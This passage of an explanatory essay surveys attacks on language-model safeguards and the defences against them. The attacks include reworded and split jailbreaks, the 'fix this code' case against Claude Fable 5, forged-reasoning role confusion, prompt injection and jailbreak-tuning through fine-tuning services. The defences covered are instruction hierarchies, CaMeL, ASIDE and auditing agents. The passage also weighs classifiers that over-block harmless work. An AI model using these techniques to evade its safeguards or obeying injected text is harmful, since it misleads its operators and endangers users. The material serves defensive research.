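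These models are long out of date, the tasks were synthetic, and security professionals might have judged the code differently, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the particular models. The strong model never gives help that its developer trained it to refuse, so strictly speaking nobody has jailbroken it. To fix this by training, the developer would have to teach it to refuse ordinary programming requests. The developer also has no record of the harmful half of the work, which the attacker can run on a private computer.

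### Wording that hides the purpose

A single request can be ambiguous too. In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) made small grammatical changes to harmful requests to make them sound like curiosity about a subject. One of their five kinds of change was the past-tense rewording that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied. On 50 harmful requests, the most effective kind succeeded 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 72% on GPT-4.1 and 82% on DeepSeek-R1. The original requests succeeded at most 4% of the time.

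The researchers then gave four models a multiple-choice test about what the user wanted. The models identified at least 99% of the original requests as harmful, but classed 94% to 99% of the reworded ones as general curiosity. Ding and colleagues call this a misreading of intent, but it isn't clear that the models were wrong. Most people who ask how a crime works have no plans to commit one, and nothing in a reworded question reveals the original request. The models' mistake may have been to give too much detail when the user's purpose couldn't be determined.

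The defences they tried on Qwen2.5-7B give this view some support. Two only added instructions to the prompt, and the third fine-tuned the model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples, each with a written analysis of intent.

| Defence on Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 4% |
| Prompt to analyse the user's intent | 55% | 16% |
| Prompt to consider whether the answer could do harm | 40% | 8% |
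| Fine-tuning on analyses of intent | 25% | 25% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that analysing intent works better than predicting the harm of an answer. On GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the intent prompt lowered attack success to 16% and 12%, while the harm-prediction prompt lowered it only to 50% and 44%. But on Qwen, the only model for which they report over-refusal, the harm-prediction prompt led to fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal. Fine-tuning stopped the most attacks, but the fine-tuned model refused a quarter of the sensitive but legitimate questions in a test set.

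Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make the weakness worse by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned two small models on 500 harmless questions with the same kinds of phrasing, such as questions about baking, the attack's success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. They made ten passes through the data, which is unusually many, so ordinary fine-tuning might do less damage.

### Claude Fable 5 and "fix this code"

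In June 2026, a dispute over an ambiguous request took Claude Fable 5, one of the world's leading models, offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. To offer Fable 5 to everyone without giving everyone its hacking abilities, Anthropic used classifiers to send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

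An external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

The report that caused the trouble came from researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS reports that several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

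On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a US government export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the US. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* that he ran a script that sent Fable 5 a request every minute, and that his access ended at 9:59 that evening.

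Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

Anthropic showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. She described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

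Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Defenders need a model to repair bugs, explain why the repairs matter and write tests to confirm that they work. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

The same code can both test a repair and demonstrate an attack. A test that confirms a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should prevent, so running it on the unrepaired program demonstrates that attack.

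Anthropic's own tests supported Moussouris's view that there was little danger. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive.

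The government still had some reason for concern. Anthropic had told the public that its safeguards blocked this kind of work, yet three plain words had got past them. Officials couldn't be sure that another short request would produce something equally harmless. Anthropic's statement that the technique involved only routine defensive work also fits poorly with the list of cyber uses it published after the model's return. That list places exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's better argument is that an attacker gained nothing from an exploit that much weaker models could write.

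Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that attackers could carry on with open-weight and foreign models.

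She had predicted this drawback. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but blocking every variant would interfere with anyone who asks a model to repair software.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

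A simple calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *L* the cost of answering a harmful request and *c* the cost of blocking an honest one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$pL>(1-p)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though 999 of every 1,000 requests at that threshold are harmless.

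The margin also reduces the effect of a jailbreak. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution, and must still cross the rest of the margin to reach dangerous ones. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as this minor kind.

The June episode exposed a less obvious drawback of a large margin. The more harmless work a filter blocks, the more ways there are to obtain "forbidden" output that is harmless. An outsider who knows only that the model first refused and then complied can mistake any of these for a serious jailbreak.

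Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could then get help with laboratory results and symptoms. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design because the same work can help develop medicines or weapons. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

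With the next version, Fable 5.1, cybersecurity defenders got part of what Moussouris had asked for. The model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from allowing work that the company used to block, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became.

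### Monitoring an account over time

If the harm lies in a combination of requests, the provider needs to examine them together. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day storage of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Its launch announcement gives no figure for how many such attacks this catches. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built carries information from one message to the next, but its 93.1% detection rate was for harmful passages, and a well-split task may not contain any.

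Probability theory suggests both why monitoring can work and why it is difficult. Each request *r* changes the odds that a user is an attacker:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\prod_i\frac{P(r_i\mid\text{attacker})}{P(r_i\mid\text{honest user})}.$$

Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and each suspicious request is three times as common among attackers as among honest users. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.003%. After six it is 0.7%, so closing the account would almost certainly punish an innocent person. After twelve it is 84%. But if the attacker spreads the twelve requests evenly over four accounts, the chance that any given one of them belongs to an attacker appears to be about 0.03%, judging by that account's requests alone.

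The calculation also treats the requests as independent, which makes monitoring look better than it is. A professional who tests company networks for weaknesses might send all twelve requests in one morning. Someone who uses two providers, or a private open-weight model for the harmful part, leaves each provider with an incomplete record.

Anthropic has since relaxed this rule for some business customers. It is introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and still runs automated checks on them. By default, the customer does any human review. Customer review should help against a stolen account or a rogue employee, but it seems a weak protection when the customer is the attacker. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which leaves no stored traffic to search for a split task.

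### Verified access and the restricted twin

For many security tasks, Anthropic itself says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The provider can check both before the conversation starts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which the company introduced in October:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
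|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals have to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams, which attack systems to test them, need evidence such as professional certifications or a record of published work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every level.

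Vetting changes how a provider should interpret the same behaviour. If it reduces the share of attackers a hundredfold, to one user in ten million, the chance that a user who sends the twelve suspicious requests is an attacker falls from 84% to 5%. The provider can then reasonably let the work continue while it investigates.

Moussouris objected in July that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. The October rules partly address this by letting independent researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software apply for Defense access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For red teams, it aims to decide within two weeks, but those applications were taking longer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that companies also gain a new kind of power when they decide which defenders get the best tools.

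The restricted twin makes these levels practical because Anthropic can relax the classifiers for vetted users without training a second model. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its current public model, Fable 5.2, whose twin is Claude Mythos 5.2. The public version performs nearly as well for most purposes. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap was larger on one coding test of the previous pair, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%.

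The twin was also useful during the June shutdown. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic already knew who those users were, which probably made the decision easier.

A twin can keep the most dangerous skills from unverified users, but it doesn't prevent the pairing of models that Jones and colleagues tested. Fable is supposed to be excellent at ordinary programming for anyone who pays, including someone who plans to give the finished code to a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

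## Text that passes itself off as another speaker

The model can't check who wrote a sentence, even though the bookseller's software can check a customer's login. The model receives the bookseller's rules, the customer's question, a web page and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens, separated by markers whose meaning it learned in training. This allows both a jailbreak, in which a customer writes part of her message as if it came from the bookseller, and a prompt injection, in which a stranger writes a book review that reads like a request from the customer. Both attacks succeed when the model gives text more authority than its author has.

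Developers can clean the text before the model receives it, train the model to respect the markers, change how the network represents text from different sources, or limit what untrusted text can make the system do.

### How a model judges who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify a speaker by the markers or by the style of the text. They added to each harmful request a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the model should comply. The passage was inside the user's message, so a model that relied on the markers would have treated it as the user's text.

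They sent 313 such requests to six OpenAI models, with one attempt each. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks had worked at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.

Absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But success fell from 61% to 10% when another language model reworded the passages to remove the target model's typical phrasing while keeping the argument. If the passages had worked by ordinary persuasion, the rewording should have reduced their success much less.

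The researchers also looked for the same effect in the models' activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a linear probe, the kind of small classifier Anthropic uses to screen traffic, to identify the role from the activations at each token.

Since the words were the same for every role, the probe could learn only how the markers changed the activations. Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a conversation about gardening and measured how strongly it classified the model's reasoning as reasoning.

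| Markers in the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| User markers around everything | 85% |

The style alone produced the same internal signal as the correct marker, and a wrong marker did not cancel it. Results were similar for other roles. In 200 real conversations, text in the style of a user still registered as 76% to 88% "user" on four open models when the markers labelled it as tool output.

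The signal also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning, success rose from 9% in the group where the forged text registered least as reasoning to 90% in the group where it registered most. In another test, an agent summarised web pages containing a hidden command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same, but the text around it attributed it to different speakers. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most.

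Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist prompt injection by recognising familiar attacks rather than by identifying who is speaking. It is harder to establish that models rely on recognising attacks than that they confuse roles, because a linear probe finds one pattern in the activations, and a model could also store the true marker elsewhere and sometimes use it. Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

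If they are right, though, training a model to distrust each new imitation of its reasoning will also make it distrust its real reasoning, because it cannot tell the two apart.

### Keeping reserved tokens out of the input

The simplest way to imitate another speaker is to copy the markers. If a customer types the characters that spell the marker for a system message, software that doesn't guard against this converts them into the real token. The model then receives what looks like a second set of rules from the bookseller.

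Software can prevent this by removing such strings from untrusted text or by encoding them as ordinary characters. If *V* is the model's whole vocabulary and *R* the set of reserved tokens, the software must convert any untrusted text *u* so that

$$\operatorname{tokens}(u)\in (V\setminus R)^{*}.$$

The result may contain any tokens except the reserved ones. If the software applies this rule to every message, web page and file, it closes the route completely. More attempts or better wording can't help the attacker, because no input produces a reserved token.

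*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains why role labels have to be correct. Providers train models to give privileged roles more influence, so text that is given a privileged label through forgery or a software error gains that influence too. Better training on roles therefore makes labelling mistakes more dangerous.

Cleaning reserved tokens out of the input doesn't stop imitations written in ordinary words. For this reason, Ackerman and Panickssery had to train their model against invented speaker labels. The forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments also needed no reserved tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also skip the cleaning.

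### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. In examples with compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to satisfy all of them. In examples with conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked one.

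Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI later added a level for the developer of an application. The order in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) is system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it precisely. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions considered so far, and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the next instruction down. Then

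$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the bookseller forbids spoilers and the customer asks for a reply in Welsh that names the murderer. If the software treats these as two instructions, the model should answer in Welsh and leave out the name.

The definition has a gap for prompt injection. A review that tells the assistant to email the customer's address to a rival shop may not conflict with any rule the bookseller wrote. If it doesn't, the definition taken literally means the model should obey the review. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as one to ignore. That is safer, but it gets in the way when a customer wants the assistant to follow the instructions on a returns form.

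Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning on deliberately simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model wrote messages to try to make GPT-5 Mini break each rule, and a short computer program checked the answer, so the model couldn't earn rewards by fooling a judge. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure. Without these tasks in training, the model scored 61% instead of 77% for helpfulness on a set of safety-sensitive conversations.

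They then paid 127 people to attack the models, letting them refine each attack.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model did better even though people tried harder to break it, but they attacked the same types of task that the training had used. Resistance to injections from outside this set rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed collection but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but judges preferred the model's answers to those of the older o1 less often (66% of the time, down from 71%).

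The training also helped with ordinary jailbreaks. With a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% for the original model to 0.7% for the trained one. The policy makes a harmful request conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, and the model had been trained on such conflicts.

### Training with separate slots for instructions and data

*StruQ* (2024) is designed for applications that process documents. Its software puts the developer's instruction in one slot and the document in another, separated by reserved markers. The researchers train the model to follow only instructions in the first slot. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) notes that StruQ and its successor, SecAlign, remove the reserved markers from untrusted data, so both defenses combine training with input cleaning.

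*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of answers to a prompt *x* that contains an injection. One answer, *y*⁺, does what the developer asked, and the other, *y*⁻, obeys the injection. It uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

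The loss falls as the model favours the right answer over the wrong one more strongly than the starting model π_ref did. Training only on right answers doesn't directly penalise the wrong one.

Optimised injections succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against undefended models. StruQ stopped handwritten injections but remained vulnerable to optimised ones. Optimised injections succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ.

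The defences were weaker than these results suggested. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), the original success rates came mainly from tests with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. With more varied tasks, optimised attacks gave significantly different results. *May I have your Attention?* also reports attacks designed to break both defences.

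### Marking every token inside the network

A marker appears once, at the start of a message, and the model has to carry its meaning through everything that follows. *ASIDE* (2025) instead marks each token. A language model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. For each pair of coordinates, the rotation is

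$$(a,b)\mapsto(-b,a).$$

For example, the pair (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original, since 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The word "send" therefore enters the network as a different input in a customer's request than in a book review, although the model still has to learn how to use the difference.

On several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, ASIDE separated instructions from data better than both the ordinary architecture and an earlier design that gave each role its own embedding. It also made injections succeed less often without any safety training, and the models remained as useful.

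An attacker can't rotate her own text, so she can't forge this mark. She may still get the model to ignore it, because the model learns how to respond to rotated text. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to test whether defences change how models represent roles, and that test would be useful here. The ASIDE experiments also covered only single exchanges, where the difference between instruction and data is clear. It can be less clear in a long conversation, where a customer may paste in a document and later ask the assistant to follow its instructions.

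### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't require a model to recognise an injection. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between a model that can act and one that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design with an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

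1. The planning model receives the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. This quarantined model has no tools, so it can't send or open anything.
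4. The interpreter stores both values with labels inherited from the notes. The planning model never reads them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the address isn't one that the user already trusts, the system can ask the user for approval.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) calls the two parts of a label sources and readers. In the simplest version of such a scheme, a value *v* computed from *a* and *b* gets

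$$\text{sources}(v)=\text{sources}(a)\cup\text{sources}(b),\qquad \text{readers}(v)=\text{readers}(a)\cap\text{readers}(b).$$

If Ann and Bob may read the agenda but only Ann may read the salary list, then only Ann may read a summary of both.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward every file to a stranger, the quarantined model might well be fooled, but the program has no step that forwards every file, and nothing in the notes can add one. An attacker could still replace Bob's address with her own, and the unchanged plan would then send her the document. Willison's original proposal had this weakness, and CaMeL added the labels and policies to fix it.

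### What the isolation costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, some with injections hidden in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, but the reference cited for this figure leads to an unrelated paper. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports results from rerunning CaMeL's published code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

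The difference between 67% and 30% probably reflects the set-up as well as the design. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output is available, so it needs a description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add such descriptions to get reasonable results. Policies also affect the results. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

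Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They tested attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked tasks per model.

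| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The average fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, but two older models account for nearly all of the drop. A developer using GPT-5.5 would have given up useful work for no measured gain. The case for using CaMeL with strong models therefore depends on attacks outside the benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of general immunity.

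Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL plans before it reads the data. An ordinary agent can fetch another document if it finds that it needs one after reading an email, but CaMeL can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. When the user asks it to do whatever a customer's email asks, the planner can plan almost nothing in advance.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

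Related designs make the same kind of trade-off. Fides has its planner choose one action at a time but hides tool results from it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes patterns whose inventors deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That restriction may suit a bookseller, whose assistant needs to do about six things.

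### Where injected text still has influence

A fixed plan protects the choice of actions better than it protects the information those actions use. For example, an attacker could put a false delivery address in an order note without giving the assistant any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on agents using GPT-5.2, and they succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence. A filter that looks for injected instructions detected none of the 108 false-data attacks, which contained no instructions to find. CaMeL with its normal policies reduced the success rate to 23.1%, and a stricter mode that also tracks the indirect influence of data on decisions reduced it to zero. Someone still has to write policies that cover every such case. According to the paper, this will probably be much harder outside a benchmark.

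False information can also determine which branch of a plan the system follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes dismissing cookie notices. Every step is in the plan, so the guarantee technically holds.

A guarantee that holds for one agent can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database and passed a summary to another, which sent messages. The first agent treated the database as untrusted, but the second received the summary as part of its instructions, and its planner followed an injection hidden there. All the attacks that still succeeded in the table worked this way. The researchers then gave agents one channel for instructions and another for data, with software that keeps untrusted values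 out of the instruction channel. After that no attack succeeded, but the change lowered the share of maintenance tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label tracking can also miss a secret's influence when the secret causes the program to skip a step, because the interpreter updates labels only for steps it runs. They built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that data can leak past its labels only through whether a program finishes. In banking tests, the alternative completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

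Asking the user to approve risky steps covers some of the remaining cases. But Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start to say yes to everything.

### When the attacker is the user

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest. It limits what a stranger's text can make an agent do, but it doesn't stop a user from asking a chatbot for harmful information. If a customer asks who the murderer is, the plan may have only one step, answering her. Forged reasoning in her message reaches the planner directly, because the system treats everything she writes as trusted.

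Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's first message for suspicious phrases and links. Like other input filters, this one would be weak against disguised requests. Against a dishonest user, the developer still depends on refusal training, output filters and control over what information and tools the model has.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection completely?

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this because a database can accept commands and data separately. A language model only predicts the next token, so he thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way.

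He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can trick it into using its privileges. Training the model and marking data can make this harder, but he recommends relying more on safeguards outside the model.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) appeared two weeks later and said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser whose agent reads pages and acts on them, so a plan fixed in advance suits it poorly. OpenAI relies on adversarial training with an automated attacker. In one example, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

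Both statements are a year old, and models have improved since. But even GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% failure rate over 15 attempts is high for an agent with access to somebody's bank account.

CaMeL is consistent with both statements, because the model that reads the untrusted text is still as easy to fool. But it keeps the plan and the data in different places, which restores some of the separation that databases have. David C recommends a cruder version of this idea, in which a model processing a party's text has only that party's privileges. While reading a stranger's review, the bookseller's assistant could then send emails on the shop's behalf only if the stranger was allowed to.

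## Attackers who can retrain the model

The measures that protect an agent from prompt injection depend on software the bookseller runs. A rival who downloads the same open-weight model can run it without that software or any filters or limits. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, and he can change the weights too.

Some customers of closed models can also retrain them, in a limited way. Several companies let customers upload training examples to fine-tune a private version of a model, which they can use but not download. The company still runs the software around that version, so it has more ways to defend it.

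### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely but leaves the knowledge behind it in place. In the invented example from the start, training cut the odds of a spoiler by a factor of about 22,000, or *e*¹⁰. Anyone who can retrain the model only has to push the odds back up:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{retrained}}=\text{odds}_{\text{original}}\times e^{-10}\times e^{10}=\text{odds}_{\text{original}}.$$

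The model learned the murderer's name in pretraining, so the new training examples don't have to include it. They only have to train the model to answer. This requires little change, because refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer and largely on a single direction in the activations.

Researchers often measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) needed to undo a safeguard. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a few steps are enough to undo ordinary refusal training.

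### Jailbreak-tuning

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial fine-tuning services prevent this. Their method trains a model to be unusually susceptible to one jailbreak, which the user then adds to each harmful request. They tried it on five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's service and Amazon's, which hosted Haiku, screened the training data for harmful content, but Google's did not.

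A language model scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored at least 0.8 on all the main models. Several strong jailbreaks that used only a prompt scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The average tuning job cost about $50.

Jailbreak-tuning mostly did not make models' answers worse, as prompt jailbreaks often do. Three of four OpenAI models scored about as well on a general knowledge test after the tuning as before, and the fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored clearly lower. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company that releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", a model that is just as capable but will help with anything.

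As in the prefill tests, the judge did not check whether the answers were correct. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. But in several cases the more recent models in the study were more vulnerable, so there is no reason to assume that other improvements to models fix this.

Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better when used in fine-tuning. If that holds beyond the few jailbreaks tested, training against the strongest prompts might also weaken retraining attacks somewhat.

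### Checks on a fine-tuning service

Screening the training data stops a customer who uploads a plain list of weapon recipes, but it works less well against a careful one. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks on one example at a time are limited in principle, because individually innocent examples can together teach a model harmful behavior. Split requests create the same problem in conversations.

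The company can also test the tuned model before the customer gets it. A standard set of harmful requests may reveal little, since some tuned models misbehave only under a condition the attacker chose. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate each fine-tuning job. The auditor could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and design tests based on what it found. The researchers ran it repeatedly on eight attacks that ordinary content screening misses and on five harmless jobs.

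| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Standard harm test only | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The auditor detected every attack at least some of the time, which is an improvement on screening. But the false-alarm rate is uncertain, because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the auditor detected only 6.2% of attacks when it had all the tools, but 45.3% when it had a smaller set.

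If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, as with filters on ordinary traffic. If one job in a thousand is malicious, 100,000 jobs will produce about 56 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so a person should check each alarm before the company acts.

Classifiers around the tuned model give the company another chance to stop misuse. The customer's training doesn't change a separate output filter, so the filter should still catch a plainly worded weapon recipe even if the model is now willing to write one. The argument by Davies and colleagues also applies here, because a tuned model can spread forbidden information over answers that each look innocent. Probes may need retraining, since fine-tuning can alter the activations they rely on.

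A company can avoid much of the problem by offering fine-tuning only on weaker models, or only to vetted customers. Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers assume the safeguards will fail completely, and show before release that the model still could not cause severe harm.

### Training that resists retraining

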